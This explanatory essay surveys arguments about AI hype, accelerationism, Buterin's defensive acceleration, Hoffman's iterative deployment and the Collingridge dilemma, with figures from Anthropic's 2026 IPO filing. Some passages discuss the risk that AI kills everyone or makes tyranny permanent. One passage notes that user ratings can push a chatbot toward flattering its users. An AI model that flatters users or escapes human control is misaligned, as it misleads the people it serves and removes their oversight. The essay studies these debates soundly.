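Bender and Hanna describe hype as the message that people must buy or invest in something early or miss out. Managers hear that competitors who adopt AI will beat them, and teachers hear that their students will be unprepared for work without AI. Both can feel this pressure without seeing the product succeed. Investors feel it too. In the second quarter of 2024, venture capital firms invested $27.1 billion in AI and machine learning companies, nearly half of their total investments for the quarter. Bender and Hanna say that such startups often had no clear way to make money.

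Hype critics call AI a "con" because they think a few companies are getting rich by taking other people's creative work, data and labor and replacing good services with imitations. They expect gig work to replace stable careers, and governments to cut staff. This can happen even if machines do the work worse than people, because the machines only have to seem good enough for an employer to justify the cuts.

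Companies also promise that AI will bring medical care, therapy, teaching and legal help to people who cannot get them now. Bender and Hanna think it will make these services worse instead. Guillaud (2025), in a French review of their book, writes that they consider AI more likely to make work harder and care worse. The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the industry's power, similarly argues in *Artificial Power* (2025) that technology companies' owners use AI to justify breaking up parts of the US federal government and directing energy supplies towards their own products.

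This argument is hard to assess because it depends on what AI is compared with. A tenant who can't afford a lawyer may have to choose between a chatbot's advice and none. A critic can reply that a cheap substitute makes it easier for a government to stop paying for lawyers. The chatbot could help this year's tenant and still leave later tenants worse off. Individual stories of harm can't show whether this happens, so someone would have to track budgets and staff after a public service adopts AI.

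Errors only partly explain some of the harms in the book. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his daughters after software searched 49 million photos and wrongly matched his driver's license photo to video of a thief. A more accurate program would have spared him, but it would have left open whether police should be able to run such searches, and it might have led them to run more.

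Bender and Hanna approve of some tools, such as spell-checkers and software that shows radiologists which parts of a scan need the most attention, because these have a well-defined task, suitable training data and proper testing. A general-purpose chatbot, by design, has no well-defined task, so it doesn't meet these conditions however well it performs.

### How hype entrenches the industry

Chowdhary, Zhang and Green (2026), three researchers at the University of Michigan, make the most explicit version of the argument about power in *Deconstructing AI Hype*. They examine the political and economic functions of hype and set aside whether its claims are scientifically valid. They describe hype as speculative, industry-led stories in which AI is transformative, inevitable and urgently necessary. They see it as a problem because it makes "AI entrenchment" easier. Entrenchment means that power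 and resources become concentrated in the AI industry, AI spreads rapidly through many sectors, and the public loses democratic control over its direction.

Other critics' work suggests how each part can come about. AI Now Institute's *Too Big to Fail* (2025) describes companies asking the US government for help obtaining chips, building permits and energy. Officials who believe AI is urgently necessary have a reason to grant these requests, and granting them adds to the companies' resources. The fear of missing out that Bender and Hanna describe speeds up adoption. The claim that AI is inevitable reduces democratic control because, if nobody can stop a technology, voters can only discuss how it arrives.

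Some people are also much better placed than others to spread these stories. *How to Study the Phenomenon of Tech Hype* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) calls those with this power "hypers". A chief executive has platforms and credibility with investors and regulators that a warehouse worker lacks, and better arguments alone would not remove that advantage.

This is why Chowdhary and colleagues reject the usual remedy of teaching people more about AI and its social effects. Morris favors that remedy, worrying that exaggerated views of AI, including the critics' own, threaten the public's AI literacy. But knowledge does not give people the power to act on it. A nurse may know exactly when a hospital's new software goes wrong and still have to use it. A manager may doubt the promises made about a product and still buy it because competitors have.

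The argument still holds if AI improves, but ignoring whether claims about AI are accurate has drawbacks. If AI really sped up drug discovery, the public might reasonably accept some concentration of power in exchange, or demand the medicines on better terms. People can't make that choice without knowing how well AI works. The word "hype" also becomes harder to use, because a story can serve the same political function whether it is exaggerated or true.

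### Contesting the industry

Chowdhary and colleagues propose contestation in place of literacy. They offer a playbook of tactics for undermining the legitimacy of those who promote AI and building enough collective power to pursue other directions for it. They illustrate the tactics with existing movements against entrenchment. They do not claim to have a simple solution, but they think the tactics together could shift the balance of power.

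A separate project, the AI Resist List, gives an idea of how varied such movements are. It covers lawsuits, worker organizing, community campaigns, art and technical tools. Tech Policy Press' *The World Is Already Resisting AI* introduces it as a public database of resistance worldwide, built with support from DAIR. Its creators want to show that AI development at any cost is not inevitable, since people are already resisting it.

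*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) offers more practical advice, based on how institutions respond to challenges. It reports that institutions often begin by denying harm or obscuring who is responsible. It recommends that opponents document harms systematically and find out early which companies supplied each part of a system. It also warns against keeping a dispute purely technical, because the institution's justifications may then shape the dispute. For instance, a family challenging a benefits decision could spend years arguing over a program's error rate without discussing whether a program should make the decision.

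This advice supports Chowdhary and colleagues' doubts about technical debate, but it also shows that contestation depends on accurate information, because one of the best ways to damage a company's legitimacy is to prove that its product does not do what the company promised. Literacy and contestation are therefore less separate than the contrast suggests.

Campaigns against data centers have become the most visible form of opposition in the United States. Local opponents have blocked or delayed dozens of projects, according to Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026). Critics of the industry disagree about how much to rely on these campaigns. Karpf, in *The Data Center Bankshot*, calls local resistance the best tool available because it could slow construction, burst a financial bubble and reopen the whole debate over AI. He compares the campaigners to the Luddites,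 who in his account broke machines because other forms of resistance were illegal or did not work. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important*, support the campaigns but worry that they obscure a larger problem, the political and financial power of AI companies. A company that loses one site can build elsewhere and keep its influence in Washington.

### Refusal and the objection to joining

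Refusal means deciding not to build, buy or use a system. Bender and Hanna's last chapter ends with strategies for refusal, though HASTAC's *CBR* (2026) notes that they do not present themselves as opponents of technology. DAIR, where Hanna directs research, holds that AI can be beneficial if people with diverse perspectives develop and deploy it deliberately. But its *Data for Change* page adds that AI is "seldom the solution". Anyone who believes this has to be willing to conclude that a system should not exist.

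DAIR's *Second Year Anniversary* lists seven principles for the institute's research, including community, accountability, interrogating power and imagination, and encourages researchers to stay embedded in the communities they know. This makes refusing AI a practical option, because a team that starts with a community's problem, instead of looking for a use for a model it already has, may find that the community needs more staff or better records.

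Bender also refuses to help improve AI. Ethan Mollick, a business school professor enthusiastic about the technology, said on a podcast that critics should try as hard as they can to make it work, because science calls for stringent tests. In *Resistance Isn't Denialism* (January 2026), Bender replied that it was not her job to do companies' beta testing or to create test cases they could use to "prove" their systems useful. She would rather help people make better decisions about the technology and support rules on data and labor.

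Her refusal points to a general objection to the participation argument. When respected critics join an AI company, they lend it credibility, and the public may assume that the company has answered their concerns. If contestation works by reducing the builders' legitimacy, joining them undermines it. Critics who join also accept the company's goal. They can argue about how to build a powerful system and how quickly, but they have little chance of persuading the company to build something else.

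Gebru's career gives the objection some support. *Finding an Alternate Way Forward with AI*, in Communications of the ACM, recounts that she joined Google in 2018 intending to change the system from within. Google later dismissed her, which shows that the employer has the final say when it disagrees with a critic, though not that insiders never succeed.

Refusing to test AI products also has drawbacks. Some of the best evidence that AI agents are unreliable comes from Rabanser and colleagues' tests of new models. Critics who refuse must rely on others to learn when an old weakness has disappeared. Mollick's request is reasonable in that respect, even if companies would benefit from the results.

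Many people also cannot refuse to use AI. In her lecture slides, *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"* (2026), Bender urges humanities scholars to resist calls to use it in teaching and scholarship. A writer who admires her replied in AI Humanist's *Emily Bender Five Ways to Resist AI* (2026) that she speaks from the relative safety of a tenured post, while most workers have to do what their boss says. This is a serious problem for refusal as a personal choice, but it also supports organizing, because a union can refuse on behalf of members who could not do so alone.

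### Moral objection and usefulness

The journalist Jesse Singal thinks that Bender and Hanna's moral outrage affects their judgment of whether AI is useful. In March 2026 he published an article about what he called AI denialism on the left, followed by *A Response To Critics Of My AI Article*. As an example, he cited Bender's advice that the writer Robert Wright consult a librarian, not AI, for a first understanding of why Rome fell. Singal thought this advice was silly, but he apologized to librarians for making their work sound like typing words into a catalog.

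Singal argues that AI's importance to the economy depends on whether it can compete with paid people at a task, not on whether it really thinks or understands. He believes it can already compete in some kinds of coding, copy-editing, translation, summarization and image generation. The writer Osita Nwanevu objected that whether AI thinks matters in practice, because it bears on whether AI can be a doctor or only a tool for doctors. Singal is right that people can measure performance without settling what thinking is, but Nwanevu's question becomes important when a system is used on cases nobody has tested, which is also where Marcus expects failures.

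Singal's experience shows how hard it is to judge usefulness. He praised a car rental company's automated phone system for being about as fluent as a human employee, but mentioned that it had given him false information. Fluency may be enough for the company to cut its phone staff, even if customers get worse answers. Bender and Hanna's argument about labor predicts this kind of outcome.

Bender had rejected the charge of denialism two months earlier. She said the label makes opponents seem afraid or poorly informed, and that the real dispute is about the harms done in AI's name. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks proving AI useful would settle the dispute. But Singal also wants the left to study AI because he shares its concern about concentrated power. Critics who underestimate what AI can do will also underestimate how many jobs it threatens, which weakens their own case.

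### Revenue, spending and the bubble

Another reply to the critics is that businesses would not pay so much for AI if it were useless. The critics answer that investors have created a bubble by paying more than future profits can justify. Widder and Hicks already described the bubble as deflating in 2024, in *Watching the Generative AI Hype Bubble Deflate*.

Anthropic's IPO filings allow a much better test than was possible then. US rules require an audit of the full-year figures in such filings but not of the interim ones, so the 2026 figures are presumably unaudited. The table combines numbers from Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026) and The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

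| Anthropic | Amount | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, 2023 to 2025 combined | $5.0 billion | Full-year |
| Revenue, second quarter of 2026 | $11.56 billion | Interim, unaudited |
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $16.96 billion | Interim, unaudited |
| Operating result, second quarter | $974 million profit | Interim, unaudited |
| Operating result, third quarter | $567 million loss | Interim, unaudited |
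| Cash and short-term investments, September 30 | $131.8 billion | Interim, unaudited |
| Commitments to purchases and leases | $895.4 billion, with $69.8 billion due within a year | Interim, unaudited |

These figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that demand is imaginary. In the third quarter alone, Anthropic took in more than three times its revenue for the previous three calendar years. Kahawatungu also reports that customers paying at least $100,000 a year rose from over 950 to over 11,900 in twelve months. According to Arizona Daily Star's *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026), these customers included more than half of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. The company also nearly broke even on its operations, so it was not simply attracting customers by selling far below cost. The Tech Portal attributes most of its $104 billion net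 loss over nine months to a non-cash charge on notes that investors can convert into shares, so the loss supports the critics less than its size suggests.

Large revenues do not prove that customers get their money's worth, because managers also pay for AI when they are afraid of falling behind. Workers' own choices are better evidence. The Philosophical Salon (2026) cites a 2025 report by the security company UpGuard in which over 80% of workers said they used AI tools their employers had not authorized, and about half did so regularly. These workers chose the tools themselves, though people can be wrong about how much a tool helps.

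The commitments are a bigger worry than the revenue. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic would bring in about $68 billion in revenue a year, slightly less than the payments due in the next twelve months. Its total commitments equal about 13 years of that revenue. It has enough cash for the near future, and the payments are spread over many years, but the plan makes sense only if revenue keeps growing substantially.

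The same is true of the companies that build the data centers. Veiga (2026) reported in June, in *AI stock slump raises the question if investors are just taking profits*, that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend up to $720 billion that year, mostly on AI data centers. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months was less than 5% of that sum. The comparison is rough, since data centers serve many customers and last for years, but it indicates how much income still has to come from elsewhere or later. The builders at first used their own cash, but by 2026 they were also raising money from investors. Amazon sold $54 billion of bonds in March, and Alphabet planned to raise $80 billion by selling shares.

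The research institute Data & Society (2026) explains why borrowing makes the system fragile. Some lenders accept AI chips as security, but the chips' resale and rental value fluctuates. If demand falls short and borrowers stop paying, the chips may lose value just when lenders need to sell them. The firms also depend on one another. Alphabet, Microsoft and Broadcom bought Anthropic shares in a private sale, and Anthropic has contracts to buy computing power from Google, Microsoft and Broadcom. Daily Sabah's *'Huge repricing': Is AI euphoria ceasing on Wall Street?* quotes a European Central Bank report that warned about such circular links.

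Investors turned sharply against the AI industry in November 2026. Anthropic sold its shares at $83, and they opened at $111.50 on November 19. Six days later they fell as low as $73.85, according to CNA's *AI stock rout deepens, with Anthropic hitting $74* (2026). By then an index of chip companies had fallen more than 43% from its June record. The yield on bonds from CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing capacity, had risen to almost 18% because investors saw a serious risk that the company would not repay them.

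The fall supports the claim that investors had paid too much but does not prove it, because inflation, proposed tariffs and election results that made tighter regulation more likely also pushed prices down. One analyst in NDTV Profit's *Nasdaq 100 Has Worst Week Since 2020 On AI Drama* thought the underlying business was intact, and another pointed out that only five of the 15 market corrections since 1983 had become bear markets. Prices can also collapse while a technology continues to spread, as they did for internet companies after 2000.

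A crash would not necessarily weaken the industry's power either. Richard Saperstein of Treasury Partners told NDTV Profit that he still liked the largest cloud companies, because they already own many data centers and could benefit if others built fewer. If smaller competitors failed, power and resources could become more concentrated, which is the first form of entrenchment that Chowdhary and colleagues describe.

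## The accelerationists' case that delay does the harm

Accelerationists focus on the harm people suffer when a useful technology arrives late, while hype critics focus mostly on the harm people suffer when companies introduce AI too early. Harm from delay is easy to overlook because nobody can identify the patients whom an uninvented drug would have cured.

In the podcast episode *Why e/acc Is Right with Beff Jezos (Guillaume Verdon)*, Adams and Hoffman (2024) identify Beff Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who founded the AI startup Extropic. The post he wrote with bayeslord in 2022 is the movement's main statement of doctrine. Marc Andreessen's version is less cosmic and reached more people. *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023), published in June 2023, calls the development of AI a "moral obligation", and *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023), published that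 October, extends the case to technology in general. His firm evidently thinks both essays are still worth promoting. In January 2026 it re-released two podcast episodes about them, Horowitz and Andreessen (2023) on the manifesto and *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023) on the earlier essay.

These texts combine separate arguments about growth, delay, markets and energy. A reader can accept any one of them and reject the others.

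### Growth and who gains from it

Andreessen argues that economic growth has only three sources: more people, more natural resources and better technology. Rich countries are losing population and resources have limits, so only technology can keep growth going indefinitely. Growth pays for nearly everything people want, including welfare programs and national defense. When workers can produce more with less, prices fall, and people spend the money they save on other things, which creates new jobs. He expects AI to add more to growth than most inventions because he thinks intelligence improves everything people do.

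The historical part of this argument is strong. Vitalik Buterin, who disagrees with Andreessen on many points, notes that life expectancy rose enormously over the past century in rich and poor regions alike. Even the two world wars look like brief interruptions on a chart of life expectancy.

Andreessen cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that innovators keep only about 2% of the value they create, and the other 98% goes to the rest of society. But this average doesn't show who in society gains. Most of the value could go to people who buy a cheaper product, while the people who used to make that product lose their jobs.

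Andreessen's answer is comparative advantage, a principle from the economist David Ricardo. A surgeon who types faster than any secretary still hires one, because typing would take time away from surgery. In the same way, people would still have work even if machines did everything better. However, the principle only guarantees that people will have something to sell, not that they will earn enough to live on. If software does an hour of clerical work for 50 cents, a clerk can't charge much more for the same hour. Wages would hold up if machines were so scarce that companies saved them for other work, but cheaper computing makes such scarcity less likely.

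Governments could tax the winners and share the money. Andreessen supports welfare for vulnerable people but rejects a universal basic income, which he thinks would turn people into "zoo animals". This is a political choice, although he calls techno-optimism a material philosophy rather than a political one. Meyer (2023) also rejects that description in *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials*.

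*The Religion of Techno Optimism*, a reply in Disconnect, objects that hardship is growing around the world and that the industry keeps putting barriers around things that used to be free or shared. The first complaint is hard to reconcile with the long rise in life expectancy. The second is stronger, because a company can increase its revenue by charging for something people already had, without improving anyone's welfare.

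### Lives lost to waiting

The argument against delay rests on the claim that AI can prevent deaths. Andreessen mentions deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire, and he expects people and machines to find new cures together. If he is right, each year of delay means the deaths of people AI would have saved. He calls these preventable deaths "a form of murder".

Drug regulation offers the best support for this argument. Regulators can expect a scandal if they approve a dangerous drug, but little criticism if they delay a good one for two years, even when people die waiting for it. This gives them a reason to be too cautious. Buterin thinks the US Food and Drug Administration has this problem, and he also cites the slow approval of covid tests and of vaccines against covid and malaria.

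Calling delay murder goes too far, because murder requires an intention to kill, and someone who wants to test a system first is also trying to prevent deaths. It is also uncertain how many deaths delay would cause. If clinical trials and hospital budgets limit how fast medicine advances, as Narayanan and Kapoor's account of slow diffusion suggests, then AI that arrives a year earlier might bring its cures forward by only a month or two.

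A bigger difficulty is that AI might also kill so many people that nobody is left to correct the mistake. In his June essay, Andreessen dismisses this as a category error. AI is not alive, he writes, so it has no goals and will not want to kill anyone. He also calls the fear unscientific because the people who hold it can't name a test that would prove them wrong.

Neither reply works well. Safety depends on what a system does, and a chess program will reliably take an opponent's queen even though it is not alive and wants nothing. Alan Jacobs, a critic who annotated a copy of the essay, noticed that Andreessen describes future AI tutors as infinitely compassionate and a few pages later insists that AI is only code. The demand for a test is fair, but it applies equally to Andreessen's prediction that AI will help cure all diseases.

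Andreessen also fears delay because rivals may not wait. Wladawsky-Berger quotes him as saying that the single greatest risk of AI is that China, and not the West, "wins global AI dominance". This counts against a pause by one country, but not against one that China also observes.

### A worked example

The argument against delay depends on how much hurrying raises the risk of catastrophe, as an example with made-up but plausible numbers shows. About 60 million people die worldwide each year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent 5% of these deaths, each year of earlier arrival saves 3 million lives. Suppose arriving a year earlier also raises the probability of a catastrophe that kills all 8 billion people by p. The expected death toll from hurrying is then p × 8 billion, so hurrying saves lives on average only if p is below 3 million ÷ 8 billion, which is 0.0375%, or about 1 in 2,700.

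| Added chance of catastrophe | Expected deaths from hurrying | Lives saved by hurrying | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 million | Hurry |
| 0.01% | 0.8 million | 3 million | Hurry |
| 0.0375% | 3 million | 3 million | Equal |
| 0.1% | 8 million | 3 million | Wait |
| 1% | 80 million | 3 million | Wait |

Other assumptions can move the threshold. If AI prevented half of all deaths instead of 5%, hurrying would be better as long as it added no more than 0.375% to the risk. Counting years of life instead of deaths lowers the threshold. If the people AI saves live 10 more years on average, but a catastrophe takes 40 years from the average person, it falls to about 0.009%. Counting the lives of future generations lowers it further.

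Accelerationists can reasonably object that a delay rarely lasts only a year. Andreessen's chief example is nuclear power. In 1973 President Nixon called for 1,000 nuclear plants by 2000, but the United States never built them. Andreessen blames the precautionary principle, which holds that people should restrain a technology until its makers show it is safe. If a one-year pause in AI turned into fifty, the same assumptions would give 150 million lost lives and a threshold of about 1.9%.

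Even so, the added risk usually decides the result, because people disagree about it far more than about the benefits. Andreessen thinks the added risk is practically zero, so in his view any delay causes deaths. Someone who thinks an extra year of safety research would reduce the risk by one percentage point has to weigh the 80 million expected deaths it would prevent against the 3 million the delay would cause.

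Hinton's estimates of 10% to 50% are for the total risk, not the added risk, so they don't show how much a year's delay would change it. Someone could accept his estimates and still oppose a pause because they think nobody would use the time well, and someone who puts the total risk at only 1% could support a pause that would halve it.

### Markets and many builders

Accelerationists also distrust the people who would manage a delay. Andreessen relies on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that a central planner can never gather the knowledge scattered among buyers and sellers. Prices carry that knowledge, and a company that misjudges its customers has to change or close.

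Jezos and bayeslord make a similar argument in the language of control theory. They regard society as a chaotic system that officials can only partly observe, using models too simple to predict the effects of a new rule. They also argue that a hierarchy has a single point of failure, because corruption at the top affects everything below. They therefore want as much variety among competitors as possible, and cite Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, a result in population genetics that links the speed of adaptation to variation.

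In a simple version of the theorem, dw̄/dt = Var(w), where w is each competitor's growth rate, w̄ is the average weighted by size, and Var(w) is the variance. Suppose half of a market belongs to firms growing by 2% a year and half to firms growing by 6%. The average is 4% and the variance is 0.0004, so the average rises by about 0.04 percentage points in a year as the faster firms gain market share. If every firm grew by 4%, none would gain market share and the average would stay the same.

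This formula defines fitness only as growth, so a factory that saves money by dumping waste in a river may count as fitter than a clean one. Andreessen writes that a sale happens only if the buyer and the seller both benefit, but that leaves out everyone else. If a company sells an AI voice-cloning program to a swindler, both benefit, while the swindler's victim, who had no part in the deal, loses her savings.

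On pollution, Andreessen replies that Americans emit less carbon per person than they did a century ago, and that the centrally planned Soviet Union was far worse for nature than the capitalist United States. Buterin thinks environmental progress also depended on people deliberately choosing its direction. The ozone layer is recovering because governments signed the Montreal Protocol. Markets did much to make solar panels cheap, but the price fell after decades in which companies and governments funded research because they worried about the climate.

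Trial and error also requires that people survive the error. Smog did terrible damage for decades, but people still had time to clean the air. Companies and customers can learn from a failed product in the same way, but not from a catastrophe that ends the market.

Accelerationists have a stronger argument when they say that regulators make mistakes too. Andreessen compares AI regulation to Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol in the 1920s. Sincere "Baptists" wanted the ban for moral reasons, while "Bootleggers" got rich from it. He says the same thing happened after the 2008 financial crisis, when reformers wanted to break up the big banks but the law Congress passed in 2010 left them larger. He expects AI companies to use safety rules to keep out new competitors. Chowdhary and colleagues would also dislike that outcome, but they would not share his confidence that free markets prevent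 it. Even without new rules, a market with many competing builders is far from certain, because a few companies are spending so heavily on data centers.

### Energy and the "will of the universe"

Andreessen and the founders of e/acc want civilization to use much more energy. Andreessen's reasons are practical, since energy provides light, warmth and goods. He wants to raise everyone to American levels of energy use and then multiply the total by 1,000, using nuclear fission and later fusion.

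Americans use roughly 10 kilowatts each, so 8 billion people using 1,000 times as much would need about 80,000 terawatts, around two-thirds of the sunlight that the Earth absorbs. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, so using that much on Earth would warm the planet by tens of degrees even if the reactors emitted no carbon. The goal makes sense only if people use most of the energy away from Earth. Jezos and bayeslord do want civilization to expand into space, where most of the available energy is.

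Their own argument starts from the physicist Jeremy England's theory of dissipative adaptation, which holds that matter driven by an outside source of energy tends to settle into forms that absorb and release that energy well. They conclude that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy that can do work) and turns it into entropy, a measure of how far energy has spread into less useful forms. They treat life, intelligence and capitalism as successive products of this tendency. The aim of e/acc is to follow this "will of the universe" and speed it up.

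The word "exponentially" presumably comes from the Crooks fluctuation theorem, a result in statistical physics that the founders cite. In one form of the theorem, the probability of a process divided by the probability of its exact reverse is e^(σ/k), where σ is the entropy the process produces and k is a constant. This explains why cups break but do not reassemble themselves. But the theorem compares a process with its own reverse, not one possible civilization with another. England's theory goes further than the theorem, but the founders get from it to capitalism through several steps that they assert without proof.

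Even if the physics were right, it would not show what anyone ought to do. One commenter on the founders' post imagined a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wills that her nutrients return to the soil. A forest fire produces entropy much faster than a living forest does, but few people would light one for that reason. The founders could answer that they value intelligence and consciousness, which a fire lacks, but that is a moral judgment they would have to defend on grounds other than thermodynamics.

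Verdon seems to have found meaning in the physics as well as an argument, and that meaning may explain the movement's appeal better than its equations do. In *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca*, he recalled that the physics pulled him out of a nihilistic belief that nothing matters if the universe will eventually run down.

It also leads the founders to a conclusion that Andreessen does not share. In their post, they declare no particular loyalty to biological life, and Verdon calls himself a "post-humanist", one of those who think that intelligence must move into other materials to reach the stars. The founders add, without offering evidence, that nobody needs to fear unconscious machines taking over, because conscious minds will outcompete them. Andreessen insists that people will own and control AI and that all machines work for us. The argument from lives lost to delay fits his view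 much better than theirs, because someone who would accept non-human successors has less reason to treat human deaths as decisive.

### Buterin's defensive acceleration

Buterin introduced d/acc in November 2023, a month after the manifesto. The "d" can stand for "defensive", "decentralization" or "differential". The idea is to speed up technologies that protect people before those that make attacks easier. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, welcomed it as a synthesis of ideas often thought to be in tension. In the worked example's terms, Buterin wants to reduce the added chance of catastrophe without giving up the lives that faster progress would save.

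Vitalik Buterin agrees with e/acc that delay does harm, and says he is uneasy about slowing technology down. But he thinks AI differs from earlier inventions because it is a new kind of mind that could surpass human minds. He takes the risk of extinction seriously. He also worries that people might live comfortably under superintelligent machines but have no more say than pets, and that AI could make tyranny permanent. Rulers have always needed many people to watch and control a country, and those people could refuse. OpenAI served over 100 million customers with 500 employees, and Buterin fears that an elite of the same size could use similar tools to control a nation.

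The fields listed in Buterin, Hanson and Dourado (2024), *d/acc closing panel*, suggest what Buterin wants to accelerate. They include protection against disease, cryptographic computer security, better ways for the public to work out what is true, decentralized AI, and resilient physical infrastructure. Investors have shown some interest. When 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, interviewed Buterin, it advertised a program that paid founders' living expenses for 12 weeks while they looked for partners and ideas, in return for an option to invest $250,000 in their companies.

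By January 2025, Buterin was summarizing d/acc as acceleration that is decentralized and democratic as well as defensive (*A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). These aims can conflict. Giving everyone access to a powerful biological model prevents a monopoly, but it also gives the model to anyone who wants to make a pathogen. Defensive and offensive uses are also often hard to separate, as with tools that find security flaws.

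Somebody also has to decide which technologies count as defensive. Buterin relies more on public debate, philanthropy and research funding than on commands, but a strict follower of e/acc might still see this as the central steering the movement opposes. Buterin's own polls suggest that many of his followers would accept more restraint than a strict follower of e/acc would. He asked them on three platforms what should happen to a technology too dangerous for general use, and large majorities preferred a ten-year delay to giving one group a monopoly. Because only his followers were asked, the polls are weak evidence of public opinion.

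### What accelerationists say about hype critics

In his manifesto, Andreessen describes a sixty-year campaign to demoralize society and lists "tech ethics" and "trust and safety" among its names. He says people who hold such ideas are captive to resentment and that their fears are unwarranted. Joe Lonsdale, an investor who admires Verdon, blames the wider culture. He thinks the public lost faith in technology as science fiction grew darker, and he presents e/acc as the remedy.

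In the June essay, Andreessen groups "AI ethicists" with AI safety experts and says that both "are paid to be doomers". The label is wrong for hype critics such as Gebru and Bender, who do not share the fear of a runaway superintelligence. Andreessen also has a financial stake in the debate, because a venture capitalist who invests in technology profits when governments regulate it lightly.

He has a better argument when he compares the alarm about AI with earlier panics over electric light, cars and radio. People often do overestimate the dangers of new inventions. But he admits that many technologies have had bad results, so the comparison can't show which warnings about AI are mistaken. According to Fortune (2023), he also complained that people who are alarmed about AI had never bothered to try it. That may be true of some, but it isn't true of researchers such as Rabanser and colleagues.

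It also doesn't describe Marcus, who has founded two AI companies. Fortune (2023) reported in October that he had responded to the manifesto by calling himself a techno-optimist too and adding that long-term optimism is no reason to ignore risks.

In his essays, Andreessen mostly answers people who think AI will be too powerful, so he hardly addresses the hype critics' claim that it works less well than advertised. If AI remains unreliable, it will prevent fewer deaths, and each year of delay will do less harm than he thinks. It may also be less likely to cause a catastrophe, which would make hurrying less dangerous. Hype critics can therefore reject both numbers compared in the worked example, so they do not have to choose a side.

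## The case for steering AI by taking part

Some of the people building AI would like it to arrive more slowly. They keep building because they expect others to carry on if they stop, and because they think builders have more influence over the result than bystanders. The two versions of this participation argument differ over who steers AI. In *Superagency* (2025), Reid Hoffman and Greg Beato expect millions of users and many competing developers to steer it together. Anthropic relies on safety-minded people working on the most powerful models.

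### Steering by use

In the introduction to *Superagency*, included in full in Griscom's *What Could Possibly Go Right?*, Hoffman starts with the fears that greeted the printing press, the telephone and the car. In 1961 labor experts warned that automation would keep adding to the "permanently unemployed", but American unemployment was lower when Hoffman was writing than it was in 1961. He concludes that people are bad at predicting the future and even worse at stopping it. Companies and countries compete, he argues, and the more powerful a technology is, the harder it is to get all of them to give it up. He thinks the surest way to prevent a bad future is to build a better one that makes the bad one harder to reach.

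Hoffman's method is iterative deployment, a term he takes from OpenAI. A company releases a useful but unfinished product. People try it on tasks the developers never thought of, and some attempts fail. The developers learn about these failures from complaints, usage data or lost customers, correct the product, and release it again. Meanwhile, schools, courts and lawmakers get to know the technology while it is still fairly weak. Hoffman wants billions of people to have hands-on access, and he thinks this approach makes it easier to change pace or direction when new evidence arrives.

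This feedback loop works well when the person who suffers from an error can recognize it and put pressure on the developer. A programmer whose AI assistant writes faulty code will probably notice and can switch to a competitor. But if an employer's software wrongly rejects a job applicant, she may never find out why, and she isn't the developer's customer. The employer won't learn that she would have been good at the job. Users can also steer a product in a bad direction. If they give higher ratings to a chatbot that flatters them, a developer who follows the ratings will make it more flattering.

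Goldman (2025), in *Reid Hoffman's new book touts humanity's 'superagency' over AI*, interviewed Hoffman about the fear of losing control. Hoffman uses "agency" to mean people's ability to make choices and influence their own lives. He said the car had reduced his agency to ride a horse down the street but increased his agency to travel further. He expects AI to follow the same pattern, with a painful transition and then a large overall gain.

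The comparison works for someone who can afford a car and wants one, but cars also changed life for people who never bought one. Once most families drove, builders put shops and workplaces where pedestrians could hardly reach them. This followed from millions of separate purchases, without anyone having to vote for it. When Goldman suggested that society could decide how much pain to accept, Hoffman said he had never seen that happen. In his view, people have a right to offer new products, others have a right to adopt them, and the market can broadly choose. He admitted that cigarettes and opioids are harder cases, so a critic could argue that some AI products belong with them.

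Hoffman tells people who abstain that refusing to shape the future "never works", because people with different futures in mind will build those instead. According to Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, he ended a talk in January 2025 by comparing AI to a World Cup match between the United States and China in which Europe is trying to be the referee. The referee never wins, he said, so Europe should "get on the field". He wants doomers and gloomers to take part too, because he thinks a wider range of views will lead to better results.

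However, people can shape AI without building it. A lawmaker can require safety tests, and a union can negotiate how a hospital uses AI. Hoffman's argument is effective against people who do nothing, but many who refuse to build or buy AI are trying to change the rules.

Some kinds of participation also bring more influence than others. Hoffman led OpenAI's first for-profit investment round in 2019, sat on its board until early 2023, cofounded the startup Inflection AI, and has been on Microsoft's board since 2017. He acknowledges that readers may see his optimism as salesmanship, and answers that he invests because he believes in the technology. That may well be true, but a board member can help choose a company's goals, while a subscriber can do little besides cancel.

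### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The social control of technology*, Collingridge (1980) gave a general reason to doubt that people can correct a technology as they go. To avoid harm, they have to know what harm the technology does while they can still change it, and they seldom do. Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) quotes his summary of the early stage: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time people see the need, change has become expensive, difficult and slow.

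*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, attributes the loss of control over a technology to groups that grow up around it and have an interest in keeping it. Even early warnings don't help much if the people who profit from a product can outlast those who issue the warnings. For example, American companies began adding lead to gasoline in the 1920s, although some doctors objected, and the government did not finish banning it from road fuel until 1996.

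Iterative deployment is a good answer to the first half of the dilemma, because people learn what AI does by using it, and they start while the systems are still weak. But each release also reduces control, because users, businesses and investors come to depend on the product. A company with spending commitments as large as Anthropic's can still adjust its product, but would find it very hard to sell much less of it.

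AI does have one advantage over cars, which is that many of its errors are easy to correct. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can change it overnight for every user, whereas a carmaker has to recall each vehicle. But the developer can't change models that people have already downloaded, and correcting a model doesn't help an office that has dismissed the staff who knew how to do the work without AI.

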